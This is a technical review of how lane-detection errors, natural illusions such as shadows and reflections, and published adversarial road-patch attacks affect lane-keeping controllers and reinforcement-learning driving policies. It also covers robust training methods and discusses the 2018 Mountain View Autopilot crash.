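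Noisy lane features would produce this pattern, since rapid errors disturb the steering more than the car's position. But the policy could equally have learned to drive this way, since its reward put little weight on heading and none on comfort. Running the same policy on the true state would have shown which explanation is right. The paper reports medians for these lane-keeping results without any measure of spread.

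### A lane follower with five states

In *Visual Autonomous Driving with Reinforcement Learning control*, Vazquez Donaire, Cañas Plaza and Calvo-Palomino used a neural lane detector other than UFLD to label the pixels of the left and right lane lines in CARLA. The software finds the midpoint between the lines in four image rows, averages the four horizontal positions, and assigns the average to one of five states. The policy is a table, learned through Q-learning, of the expected total reward for each of five actions in each state. The car drove at about 30 km/h, and training levelled off after about 550 episodes.

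Dividing the position into five states changes how errors affect the steering. If the detector misplaces the lane centre by 40 pixels in one of the four rows, the average moves by 10 pixels. The action doesn't change if the average stays in the same state, but the policy may immediately switch to a different steering command if the average crosses a boundary. A derivative would be zero in the first case and undefined in the second. Error injection would work, but Vazquez Donaire and colleagues did not try it or run the policy on the true state.

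The detector's output also determines the reward, which is highest when the detected lane centre is within 15 pixels of the middle of the image. The rise in reward during training therefore doesn't measure how far the car was from the real lane centre. The paper warns that controllers like this one depend heavily on perception, and it recommends retraining the detector on real images before using it outside the simulator.

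At first, the paper's simulator ran independently of the learning program, so the program calculated each reward from an earlier state than the one it was rating. Changing the rewards and the learning settings did not help. Training succeeded only after the researchers made the simulator wait for the program at each step. The problem was the timing of the training data, not the accuracy of detection, and the paper gives no measurements of the delay. Still, the result suggests that accurate lane features can be useless for learning if they arrive at the wrong time.

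### Injecting errors into other cars' positions

The clearest example of error injection into a learned policy concerns other vehicles, not lanes. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a policy that decides once a second whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its input is a grid of one-metre tiles showing the positions and speeds of nearby cars. At every time step of the test, they added an error of up to 5%, 10% or 15% of each car's distance to its position. They counted collisions in 100 simulated one-minute drives.

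| A new car enters every | No error | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 seconds (as in training) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Makantasis and colleagues call the policy very robust in light traffic. The counts are too small to support much more than that. If no collision occurs in 100 drives, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In the heaviest traffic, a rise from two collisions to four could easily be chance. The results suggest that errors matter more when there is less space between cars, which is plausible.

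The test was also mild because the error was proportional to distance. A 10% error moves a car 100 m away by 10 m but a car 10 m away by only 1 m, so the error shrinks as the danger gets closer. Lane-detection errors don't shrink this way. A lasting offset error of 0.2 m is still 0.2 m when the car is about to touch the line, and by then it is a larger share of the remaining distance.

A longer paper from the same year, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019), repeats the test in the traffic simulator SUMO. With errors of 5% and 10%, there were no collisions in any set of 100 drives. But this time hand-written safety rules could override the policy. Without those rules, the policy had collided in 2% to 4% of drives even with exact positions. The absence of collisions is therefore better evidence about the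 combined system than about how much the policy depends on accurate input.

Average speed gives a better hint of the policy's response. With perfect drivers around it, the car averaged 19.87 m/s without errors, 19.88 m/s with 5% errors and 19.65 m/s with 10% errors. Its speed also varied more between drives as the errors grew. Recording only collisions would have missed both changes. For lane keeping, this is a reason to measure the car's deviation as well as how often it leaves the lane, and to switch off any safety check while measuring the policy.

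### Leaving a feature out

Some papers train one policy with a feature and another without it, and treat the difference as the feature's importance. *BLIP-FusePPO* does this for a lane-keeping policy that receives a camera image, distance readings, a text-based description of the scene and the output of a PID controller. The PID output is calculated from the car's lateral error, and the policy doesn't have to follow it. Without the PID output, training was more erratic and performance sometimes collapsed.

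This shows that the PID signal helped the policy learn, but not what would happen if the signal were wrong on the road. The policy trained without it could learn to use the image instead, while a policy trained with it may have come to rely on the signal. The evidence is also limited to training curves, because the paper's comparison of lane-keeping accuracy over 100 test drives leaves out the version without the signal.

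The effect of a detection error also depends on which signal the policy receives. If the policy received a PID output, the error would affect that input through the proportional, integral and derivative terms. A constant error would make the integral term grow until it reached its limit, and flicker would show up strongly in the derivative term. A policy that received the plain offset would avoid both effects.

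### Policies that use UFLD

No published study appears to have measured how strongly a learned policy depends on lane features from UFLD or UFLDv2, although a recent one may have gone unnoticed. Results with other detectors provide only partial evidence about this dependence.

The argument about constant offset errors applies to any detector, including UFLD. UFLD probably also does worse in positions that are rare in its training images, since both the map predictor in CARLA and the CNN in Duckietown did.

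The size of the effect does not transfer between systems. Li and Okhrin's main perception module combines many short line segments into one estimate, so a few bad segments may have little influence, whereas UFLD can move a whole line to a seam or put it in the wrong slot. ROACH receives tens of thousands of pixels for the lane lines alone, and most of them can be right when some are wrong, but a policy with three lane features lacks that redundancy.

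The effect of a lane-detection error also depends on speed. The Duckietown robots covered about 2.4 lane widths per second in their slow mode, while a car at 25 m/s in a 3.6 m lane covers almost seven. The car therefore travels much further, relative to lane width, during a one-second error, which can carry it across a line. A policy that coped with a given percentage error on a model road could fail with the same percentage error on a motorway.

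## How do shadows, worn markings and deliberate attacks mislead the car?

Shadows, faded paint and deliberate markings can all make a lane detector detect a plausible lane in the wrong place, and the car steers along it. Researchers have produced this failure in simulators, on recorded video and on small robot cars, and a fatal crash in 2018 followed the same pattern. Most of the cars had conventional steering controllers, and none of the tests described here used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to steer by lane features. The tests therefore show how badly perception can fail, but not how such a policy would respond.

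### Shadows, reflections and damaged roads

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* introduces LanEvil++, a test built from 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator. It covers 14 types of misleading road appearance in four groups:

- road damage (cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails that resemble lines)
- traffic that hides the lines (pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles)
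- shadows (from streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires)
- reflections (of sunlight, of streetlights and from other vehicles)

Each type comes in five levels of severity. The researchers trained seven detectors on 40,000 clean simulated images and tested them on 50,292 others, comparing each altered scene with its clean original. On average, accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49.

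| Cause | UFLD accuracy, clean → altered | UFLD F1, clean → altered | Average F1 drop, seven detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 68.5 → 65.9 | 24.5 → 21.3 | 3.9 |
| Traffic | 67.6 → 65.6 | 31.9 → 28.2 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | 74.0 → 67.7 | 36.3 → 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | 70.9 → 64.5 | 30.8 → 20.0 | 13.4 |
| All | 69.9 → 65.5 | 31.7 → 23.6 | 10.5 |

The paper calls shadows the most disruptive group, and they did reduce accuracy the most (by 7.2 points, against 6.9 for reflections). But reflections reduced F1 slightly more. For UFLD, reflections reduced both scores slightly more than shadows did.

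UFLD lost fewer F1 points than the average detector, but it started from a lower score. It lost about a quarter of its score on the clean images, the largest share among the seven detectors. GANet, a keypoint detector, lost the most points but still scored 68.6 on the altered images, more than twice UFLD's score on the clean ones.

The averages also cover a wide range of drops in accuracy, from 2.5 points at the mildest level to 19.1 at the most severe. If all five levels counted equally, the average drop would be at least 5.8 points, even if levels two to four did no more harm than level one. The most severe images therefore seem to carry little weight in the headline figure.

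None of the 14 types covers worn lane lines. The closest evidence on UFLD is its score on CULane's "no line" images, where it does worst, but those images also include roads that never had markings.

The drops were larger on real photographs than in the simulator. For *LanEvil*, the earlier version of the benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) picked 1,400 real images covering all 14 types. Compared with matching normal scenes, the accuracy of LaneATT, trained on the TuSimple highway images, fell by 13.6 points with shadows, 12.8 with reflections, 8.6 with traffic and 7.5 with road damage. The researchers selected the images for these effects, so the result does not show how often a driver would meet them.

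### What the cars did

LanEvil++ connected openpilot to CARLA to test whether the errors affected the steering. It ran eight scenes, two from each group, five times each with a speed limit of 72 km/h. A scene counted as misleading the car if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, the limit Sato and colleagues had used for local roads.

With road damage, openpilot exceeded that limit in 92.31% of frames. In one scene, tyre marks led it into a wall. The percentage counts frames, so it doesn't show how many of the ten road-damage runs failed, and the paper doesn't report the same measure for openpilot on clean roads. The runs also began only 5–10 m before the altered stretch, which left the controller little time to settle.

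LMDrive, the driving system built on a language model, was tested with and without the illusions in eight scenes, with five runs each. It exceeded the limit in 77.5% of cases with the illusions and 11.25% without them. Since 11.25% of 40 runs is 4.5 runs, the paper may be counting something other than whole runs. LMDrive is a learned system, but it does not steer by a short list of lane features.

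Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program, failed differently in the 2024 tests, stopping in six of eight scenes. A car that stops for a shadow stays in its lane, but on a fast road it could be hit from behind.

The clearest results come from tests of two small robot cars on a tabletop track. The researchers used overhead lights to cast real shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. The first car, a JetBot, used LaneATT and a hand-written rule that chose between left, right and straight every half second. It completed 32 of 40 runs on the clean track and 9 of 40 with the shadows and patches. The second, a LIMO, took its commands from vision-language models, and its completed runs fell from 23 of 40 to 4 of 40. These differences are far too large to be chance, but a car moving at 0.2 m/s and steering in three fixed directions differs greatly from a car on a motorway.

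Zhang and colleagues also report that when they drove a real car through misleading shadows with its driver assistance on, its steering deviated noticeably. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the car or giving measurements.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at 114 km/h, and the driver died. Although Autopilot was not a reinforcement-learning policy, the crash is the best-documented case of lane perception misdirecting a car, because investigators recovered the car's records.

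In its accident report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the US National Transportation Safety Board places the Tesla's error at a gore, the triangle of pavement between a motorway and an exit lane. A gore has a solid white line on each side, so it can look like a lane to a camera. This one had no hatching inside, and the line on its right, between it and the Tesla's lane, had faded along the first half.

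The sequence took six seconds:

| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6° to the left |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | The car was near the middle of the gore, no longer detected a car ahead, and began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards its set speed of 121 km/h |
| 0 s | 0 m | The car hit the barrier without having braked or given a warning |

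GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the findings, adds that the vision system lost the lane lines, began to follow lines to the left, and about 3.5 seconds before impact picked up a right-hand line with high confidence. By then it was following the two edges of the gore. This is the neighbouring-line error described earlier, in which real lines are assigned to the wrong lane, and a check on the detector's confidence would not have caught it.

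The steering command was also unremarkable. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, a typical ratio, the front wheels turned by less than 0.4°. By the earlier formula for a held steering error, holding that angle for two seconds at 105 km/h would move a car with a 3 m wheelbase about 3.7 m sideways. The real command probably varied, but a limit on steering angle would not have stopped it.

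The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. It concluded that the missing hatching probably did not contribute, and Tesla told investigators that hatching would not have affected the software installed at the time. The faded edge line could plausibly have contributed, but the NTSB did not name it as a cause in any of its 23 findings.

In its probable cause, the NTSB also cited the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to likely distraction by a game open on his phone and to too much reliance on Autopilot. The car detected no force from his hands on the steering wheel in the last six seconds before the crash.

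The NTSB also criticised the safeguards. Autopilot measured the driver's attention only by force on the steering wheel, and in those conditions it gave no warning for the first three minutes. Tesla told drivers not to use the system where markings were absent, faded or ambiguous, but the software did not enforce this. The collision-warning and braking systems were not designed to recognise the end of the barrier. A crash cushion in front of the barrier had been out of order since another car hit it 11 days earlier, and the NTSB thought the driver would probably have survived if it had worked.

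In 15 days of records from the driver's morning commute, investigators found two earlier occasions when Autopilot made the same error and steered left, apparently near the same gore. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

### Deliberate attacks on the lane detector

The best-studied attack uses a patch on the road that looks to a human driver like dirt or a repair. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reported a first result, in which such a patch made a driver-assistance system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

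In the fuller study later that year, Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the car sideways by the limits given earlier (0.735 m on a highway, 0.285 m on a local road) within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. They calculated openpilot's path with and without the patch on 40 recorded drives, testing an attack to the left and one to the right on each. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of the 80 cases, depending on how visible the patch was. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. These results are for openpilot's MPC, not a learned policy.

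Three further tests each made one part of the attack more realistic. In a driving simulator, openpilot hit a concrete barrier in one scenario and an oncoming truck in the other from all 18 starting positions, with ten runs per position in each scenario. In a 1:12 scale model with a printed road and a real openpilot camera, the software's steering output was 24.5° to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it. With the patch, the output stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under 12 lighting levels.

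The third test used a real Toyota Camry on a little-used road. Instead of using a patch, Sato and colleagues fed the false lane lines directly into openpilot in place of the detector's output. The car hit cardboard obstacles beside its lane in all ten trials, although its automatic emergency braking was on. Another test used a printed patch with a real camera, but none combined a printed patch with a moving car.

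According to Sato and colleagues, Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla on Autopilot follow false lane lines by putting white stickers on the pavement. The road there had no real lines for the car to follow instead, and Autopilot was not designed for those conditions.

Sato and colleagues tested how much that matters by drawing false white lines on roads that already had markings, again on recorded video. They tried every position and kept the most harmful. The shortest lines pushed openpilot out of its lane in 2.5% of cases and the longest in 54%. A short bright mark near a clear lane line will therefore rarely mislead openpilot, but a long seam or tyre mark in an unlucky position might.

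An attacker plants a backdoor before the car is on the road, by altering a detector's training images so that it learns to misplace lane lines whenever a chosen object or pattern is in view. Several of the LanEvil researchers published such an attack on lane detectors in 2024. Normal test images don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored detector can score as well on them as a clean one. If an engineer downloaded a backdoored copy of UFLD and trained a policy on it, the training wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the trigger wouldn't appear there.

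The table shows how closely each test resembled driving a real car on a real road. The four-detector comparison described earlier, in which patches tripled UFLD's deviation, also used altered recordings.

| Test | What misled the car | Setting | What steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanEvil++, openpilot | Simulated road damage | Simulator | Hand-designed controller | Over the limit in 92% of frames |
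| LanEvil++, LMDrive | Simulated illusions | Simulator | Learned system | Over the limit in 77.5% of cases, 11.25% without illusions |
| LanEvil++, JetBot | Real shadows and surface patches | Tabletop track | Hand-written rule | Completed runs fell from 32 to 9 of 40 |
| Patch on recorded drives | Patch added to the video | Simulated motion | Hand-designed controller | Success in at least 97.5% of cases |
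| Patch in simulator | Simulated patch | Simulator | Hand-designed controller | Collision from every starting position |
| False lines in a Camry | Altered detector output, no patch | Real road | Hand-designed controller | Collision in 10 of 10 trials |
| Tencent's stickers | Real stickers, no real lane lines | Real car | Autopilot | Followed the false lines |
| Mountain View | Existing markings | Public highway | Autopilot | Fatal crash |

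### Is a learned policy easier to attack than a controller?

To design a misleading pattern, an attacker usually calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the system's output, then adjusts the pixels step by step. Sato and colleagues note that earlier attacks on end-to-end networks targeted the steering angle directly. Sato's team could not do this with openpilot because the calculation generally does not pass through its model predictive controller (MPC). They tried to bend the detected lane lines instead and relied on the controller to follow them.

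A learned policy would remove this obstacle because it is a neural network, and an attacker with a copy can calculate how the steering depends on the lane features. If the software averages over UFLD's cells and fits a curve to the points, the attacker can extend the calculation back to the pixels. The attacker could then search for the combination of offset, heading and curvature errors that the policy responds to most strongly, so that the errors add up instead of partly cancelling as they did in the seam example.

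The lane features also limit what an attacker can do, because a pattern on the road can only make the policy steer for a different lane. If the policy behaves sensibly for every lane it might receive, the worst outcome is that the car competently follows a false lane, as it did at Mountain View. With an end-to-end network, a pattern could trigger steering that suits no lane at all. But such a network can also use evidence that the lane features leave out, such as a kerb or the path of the car ahead.

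The two robot cars allow a rough comparison of these designs. The illusions cut completed runs by 57.5 percentage points for the car with a lane detector and by 47.5 for the LIMO, which was driven by vision-language models and was less reliable to begin with. The LIMO was therefore still vulnerable without a separate lane detector. One of its models, Dolphins, had lost only 1.4 points on the benchmark's questions about altered scenes, so its answers were evidently a poor guide to how the car would drive.

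### Do small, well-timed errors do more harm than large constant ones?

For a policy that damps its own movements well, the answer is no, as long as the road is straight and the lane is clear. The earlier linear model shows why. At 25 m/s, with the same gains, an offset error of 0.5 m that appears for a limited time moves the car as follows:

| Duration of the error | Largest movement of the car |
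|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 7 cm |
| 0.5 s | 32 cm |
| 1 s | 47 cm |
| Constant | 50 cm |

An error lasting half a second would have to be about 0.32 m to do as much harm as a constant error of 0.2 m. Even an attacker who could switch the error from one side to the other at the worst possible moments would do only about 2% more harm than a constant error of the same size.

The timing of an error matters more if the policy is poorly damped. If training had produced a heading gain k₂ of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the car would sway after every correction. An error that changed sides in step with the swaying could then move the car 2.4 times as far as a constant one, so a 0.2 m detection error could move it 0.48 m. The training rewards described earlier don't guarantee good damping, so engineers would have to measure it for each policy.

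The patch experiments also show that an attack has to keep working as the car moves. Sato and colleagues compared their method, which accounts for how the car moves after each false reading, with one that optimises the patch for a single camera image. At the shortest patch length, their method succeeded in 66% of cases and the single-image method in none.

The same error can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the situation. In the earlier dropout example, losing the lines for a second mattered only because the road was bending. At Mountain View, the car had twice steered left in a similar way without harm, because the driver was holding the wheel. The same kind of steer killed him on a morning when he was inattentive and not holding the wheel, with a barrier straight ahead and a broken crash cushion.

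Small errors can also have large effects where the car has to choose between two lanes. Near the tip of a gore, the correct lane and the false one nearly overlap, so a shift of a few centimetres could decide which lines the detector follows. If it follows the false lane, the error grows as the two paths separate. The linear model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the error stays within a fixed limit.

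### Are attacks too rare to matter?

The practical case against worrying about patches is fairly strong, since someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods. Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who has the same driver-assistance system as the victim, knows fully how it works, has recorded the target stretch of road and can place a large patch there. Across three versions of openpilot's detector, a patch made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average.

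This objection doesn't apply to shadows, reflections and confusing road layouts, which require no attacker and can be as persistent as a patch. The Mountain View gore apparently misled the same car on two of 15 recorded mornings before the crash, and other cars with the same software could have had the same problem there. That rate applies only to one bad location. LanEvil++ bases its choice of types partly on US and British crash records that list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors, but those records mostly concern what human drivers failed to see. The rate per thousand kilometres at which natural illusions push a lane-keeping car out of its lane remains unknown.

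The attack studies are still useful as a worst case. They show that a road surface can shift a detector's output so far, and for so long, that neither the controller nor an attentive driver can keep the car in its lane. Nothing in openpilot's steering stage rejected the false lane in these studies, so a shadow that moved the detected lines in the same way would steer the car the same way.

Defending a detector against attacks doesn't necessarily protect it against natural illusions. When Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT and UFLD on images altered to cause the largest possible errors, a standard defence against attacks, accuracy on the LanEvil illusions fell by 1.45 points. A method aimed at the illusions found image regions that had wrongly drawn the detector's attention and pasted them into other training images. This raised accuracy by 3.76 points on average. The LanEvil++ version also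 uses regions that the detector wrongly ignored, and raised accuracy by 4.23 points.

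## Can a policy be trained to tolerate lane-detection errors?

Training can help a policy cope with brief lane-detection errors and errors it can recognise, but it can't teach the policy to correct a lasting offset that looks exactly like a correct reading. Researchers have trained policies with realistic errors, worst-case readings and disturbed actions, and have given policies memory or a confidence value. Most of the driving tests used learned policies that control only speed. The main exception is the snow study by Aghdasian and colleagues, whose policies also steer, but it doesn't separate the effects of better perception from those of better training.

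### Training on realistic errors

The most direct method is to put the detector, or a perception error model, into the training loop while computing the reward from the true state. The policy then learns from the consequences of the errors, and what it learns depends on how long the errors last.

The easiest error to simulate is independent Gaussian noise, a new random value in every image. One extra setting makes the noise persistent:

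bₜ₊₁ = ρ·bₜ + σ·√(1 − ρ²)·wₜ

Here bₜ is the offset error in image t, σ is its typical size and wₜ is a new random number with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent when ρ is 0 and constant when ρ is 1. At 20 images per second, errors that last about a second correspond to a ρ of about 0.95. σ is the same in all three cases, so you can't tell how hard the training was from the size of the training noise.

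Training with independent noise would teach a policy with memory to rely too much on averaging. Averaging the last 20 readings cuts independent 0.2 m errors to about 4.5 cm, but if the errors last about a second, it cuts them only to 17 cm. Unless the policy also corrects for the car's own movement, averaging adds almost half a second of delay, more than twice what the earlier linear model can tolerate at 25 m/s.

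Training with independent noise can also harm a memoryless policy, because it favours a low offset gain k₁. In the linear model, halving k₁ cuts the sideways movement caused by such noise by about 30%, but reduces the movement caused by errors lasting a second only from 17 to 15 cm. A lower k₁ also increases the shift caused by a constant heading error, so this training could make the policy more vulnerable to a misaligned camera.

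Errors also depend on the car's position and heading in the lane. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), which used a hand-designed lane-keeping controller in simulation, the error in the estimated offset was small when the car was near the centre and pointing along the lane, but unpredictably large elsewhere. The paper's method first tunes the controller's parameters assuming perfect perception. It then looks for situations in which the car fails with the real perception module, fits an error model to those failures, and tunes the controller again.

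An error model built from recordings of careful human driving would therefore be too mild. A better one would use sequences recorded from many positions and replay the errors in all three lane features together. No published study appears to have used the same lane detector to compare policies trained this way with policies trained on independent noise.

### Training against the worst reading

Instead of imitating a detector, engineers can train the policy against an adversary that chooses the most harmful reading within set limits. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process:

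ŝ ∈ B(s)

a ~ π(· | ŝ)

s′ ~ P(· | s, a)

When the car is in true state s, the adversary picks a reading ŝ from B(s), the set of readings allowed in that state, and the policy π chooses an action a based on ŝ. The next state s′ depends on the true state and the action, not directly on the reading. If the car is 0.3 m left of centre and B(s) allows errors of up to 0.2 m, the adversary can report any offset from 0.1 to 0.5 m left, but it can't directly change the car's actual position.

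*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes errors in what a policy observes, such as lane-detection errors, from the robust Markov decision process, in which the worst case changes how the world responds to an action, as a slippery road does. Both problems are called "robust reinforcement learning", but a policy trained for one isn't necessarily prepared for the other.

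The 2020 theory also limits how much total reward the adversary can take away:

max over s of [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ κ · max over s and ŝ of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

κ = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|r|

V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s with correct readings, and V_adv(s) is that reward under the worst adversary. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the policy's distribution of actions changes, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The discount factor is γ, and max|r| is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step.

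The bound is very loose for driving. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, κ is about 19,800, but the total reward can't fall by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if D_TV stays below about 1%. Suppose the policy draws its steering from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians and has the usual offset gain of 0.05 radians per metre. An offset error of 1 cm then produces a D_TV of about 1%, and an error of 0.2 m produces a D_TV of about 20%.

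The bound's practical use is to suggest a training penalty. If similar readings produce similar actions, the right-hand side is small. Training therefore minimises:

usual loss + λ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D measures the difference between the two action distributions, and λ sets how much weight smoothness gets. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, D can be the squared change in average steering, up to a constant factor. At each training step, the program searches the allowed range for the reading that changes the steering most, then adjusts the policy to reduce that change.

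### What smoother steering costs

In the linear model, offset errors of up to 0.2 m and heading errors of up to 1° change the steering by at most 1.2°. A smoothness penalty that halved both gains would reduce this to 0.6°. But if both errors were constant, the car would still settle 0.41 m from the centre, because that distance depends on the ratio k₂/k₁, which halving both gains doesn't change.

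The smoother policy would also drive worse when the detector is right. Half a degree of unwanted steering, for example from a worn suspension, would move the car 0.35 m instead of 0.17 m. The car would sway more after each correction because its damping ratio would fall from 0.82 to 0.58 (at 1, a car returns to the centre without overshooting).

Minimising the car's worst deviation would instead raise the offset gain, k₁. For a well-damped policy, the worst detection error is close to constant, as the earlier attack example showed. Doubling k₁ while keeping k₂ the same reduces the resulting shift from 0.41 m to 0.30 m. However, the car then reacts more to noise, and the total delay it can tolerate at 25 m/s falls from 0.21 to 0.15 seconds. Penalising steering changes is therefore a poor substitute for penalising the car's deviation.

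Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, make a related criticism. They point out that smoothness penalties ignore how the environment responds over time and can fail against stronger attacks. Their alternative is to change the input. If the policy's average action can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, the lost reward is limited by the distance between the correct and altered inputs after processing:

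max over s of [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ ζ · max over s and ŝ of ‖T(s) − T(ŝ)‖

Software can process the measured lane offset before the policy uses it, for example by rounding it to the nearest 0.2 m. Readings of 0.02 and 0.05 m then both become 0, so a 3 cm error disappears. But readings of 0.09 and 0.11 m become 0 and 0.2 m, which turns a 2 cm error into a 20 cm one. Rounding also doesn't remove a lasting 0.2 m error. Luu and colleagues tested learned policies on simulated robots, not cars, and found rounding-type defences surprisingly effective against existing attacks.

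### Driving tests from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies trained driving policies against worst-case readings. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called IGCARL, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CARRL. Both studies simulate a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO. The policy controls only acceleration. It receives the car's own speed and heading and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles, but no lane features.

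In both studies, the adversary is a learned policy rewarded only for causing collisions. It first chooses a target acceleration for the car, then calculates a small change to the car's inputs that will produce it. Earlier adversaries were often designed to lower the driving policy's total reward, which they could do by making the car slow or uncomfortable instead of unsafe.

IGCARL adds two constraints to the driving policy's training. One limits how much the policy's action may change when the adversary alters the readings. The other uses the adversary's estimate of collision risk to keep the policy from choosing dangerous actions when the readings are correct.

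CARRL's adversary is allowed to attack only about five of the 30 steps in an episode, so it has to learn when an error matters most. Since this leaves few examples of attacks, CARRL stores them separately and uses them for half of every training batch. The table gives the share of drives completed without a collision for CARRL and for SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm without protection against these errors.

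| Largest input change | SAC, 2025 study | IGCARL | SAC, 2026 study | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 96.0% | – | – |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 74.5% | 43.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 87.2% | 12.8% | 95.6% |
| 0.07 | – | – | 9.2% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training clearly helped against the larger attacks, but under the smallest attack the unprotected SAC policy did slightly better than IGCARL. The two methods' columns can't be compared directly because IGCARL's adversary could attack at every step.

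IGCARL also did better against changes of up to 0.05 than against changes of up to 0.03. Raising the limit can't make the worst possible attack milder, because the adversary could still use the smaller changes. So either the policies were trained separately for each limit, or the adversary failed to find the worst attack. Either way, 87.2% is the success rate against one particular adversary, not a guaranteed minimum.

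IGCARL slowed normal driving less than CARRL did. Without attacks, IGCARL averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% slower than a policy trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s. Some of CARRL's safety may come from driving slowly. A comparison with a PPO policy held to the same speed would have helped test this.

CARRL's advantage also shrank when the attacks persisted, as lane-detection errors can. When Wei and colleagues removed the limit of five attacks and let the adversary alter every reading, CARRL only matched the success rate of the best existing methods, although it had about 27% fewer collisions.

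Fan and colleagues give further evidence that smoothness isn't enough. They measured how much each policy's action changed after a small change in one reading. Among the comparison policies, the one trained with the TD3 algorithm had the smallest changes in action, but it completed only about 5% of drives under the strongest attack. It was already a weak driver, completing 74% of drives without attacks, so the result exaggerates how little smoothness helps. In one plotted episode, several other policies crashed after a series of small changes that each had little effect.

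Research on attacks often treats perception and policies separately. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reviews 86 studies of attacks and defences, but concentrates on the learned policy and does not cover attacks on perception components. Research on policies that steer by lane features should cover both, because the adversary should be limited to combinations of errors that a lane detector can produce.

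### Giving the policy memory

A policy with memory can compare each reading with the ones before it. At 25 m/s, a car pointing 1° away from the lane direction moves 2.2 cm sideways between images. A road seam that shifts one detected line by 0.52 m moves the estimated lane centre by 0.26 m at once, about 12 times as far. A policy trained on such jumps can learn to give them little weight.

A policy with memory can also detect a constant heading error. If the car really pointed 1° left of the lane, its offset would change by 0.44 m every second, so a detected offset that stays the same means the heading reading is wrong. In the linear model, correcting for this error would reduce the car's shift from 0.41 to 0.2 m. The remaining 0.2 m comes from the constant offset error, which the policy can't detect even with a long memory.

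### Giving the policy a confidence value

A detector could also tell the policy how reliable each reading is. The ideal use of that information is a weighted average:

weight of the new reading = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σᵣ²)

σₚ is the uncertainty of the position predicted from earlier readings, and σᵣ is the uncertainty of the new reading. Suppose σₚ is 0.1 m and the new reading differs from the prediction by 0.4 m. If the detector reports an uncertainty of 0.2 m, the weight is 0.2 and the estimate moves by 8 cm. If it reports 0.05 m, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate moves by 32 cm. A policy that has learned to trust the confidence value will therefore follow a confidently wrong reading more closely than one that never receives it.

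In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested a learned policy with perfect information about its perception errors. The errors concerned other vehicles, not lanes. The policy had to drive 150 m along a straight road in CARLA as quickly as possible without hitting the cars in front, using only the throttle and brake.

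The policy received a small overhead image of the road (4 by 25 pixels) and six other values, including its speed and distance from the lane centre. The researchers removed vehicles from the image for 50 to 400 time steps at a time, so the errors persisted, unlike independent noise. The informed policy also received four inputs that identified any missing vehicles.

They trained three policies for two million steps each:

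| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct image | Usually finished when the image was correct, but always crashed when the nearest car in front was missing and the car behind was visible |
| Faulty image, no warning | Finished about 70% of drives with a correct image; with a car in front missing, crashed or waited until time ran out |
| Faulty image, with warning | Finished 33% of drives in which the errors came and went |

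Training with errors made the policy cautious even when there were none, but warning it of errors reduced this caution. The policy that received warnings braked less in every test than the one that didn't, and it followed the car in front more closely. In one plotted drive, it closed the gap when told that its view ahead was correct.

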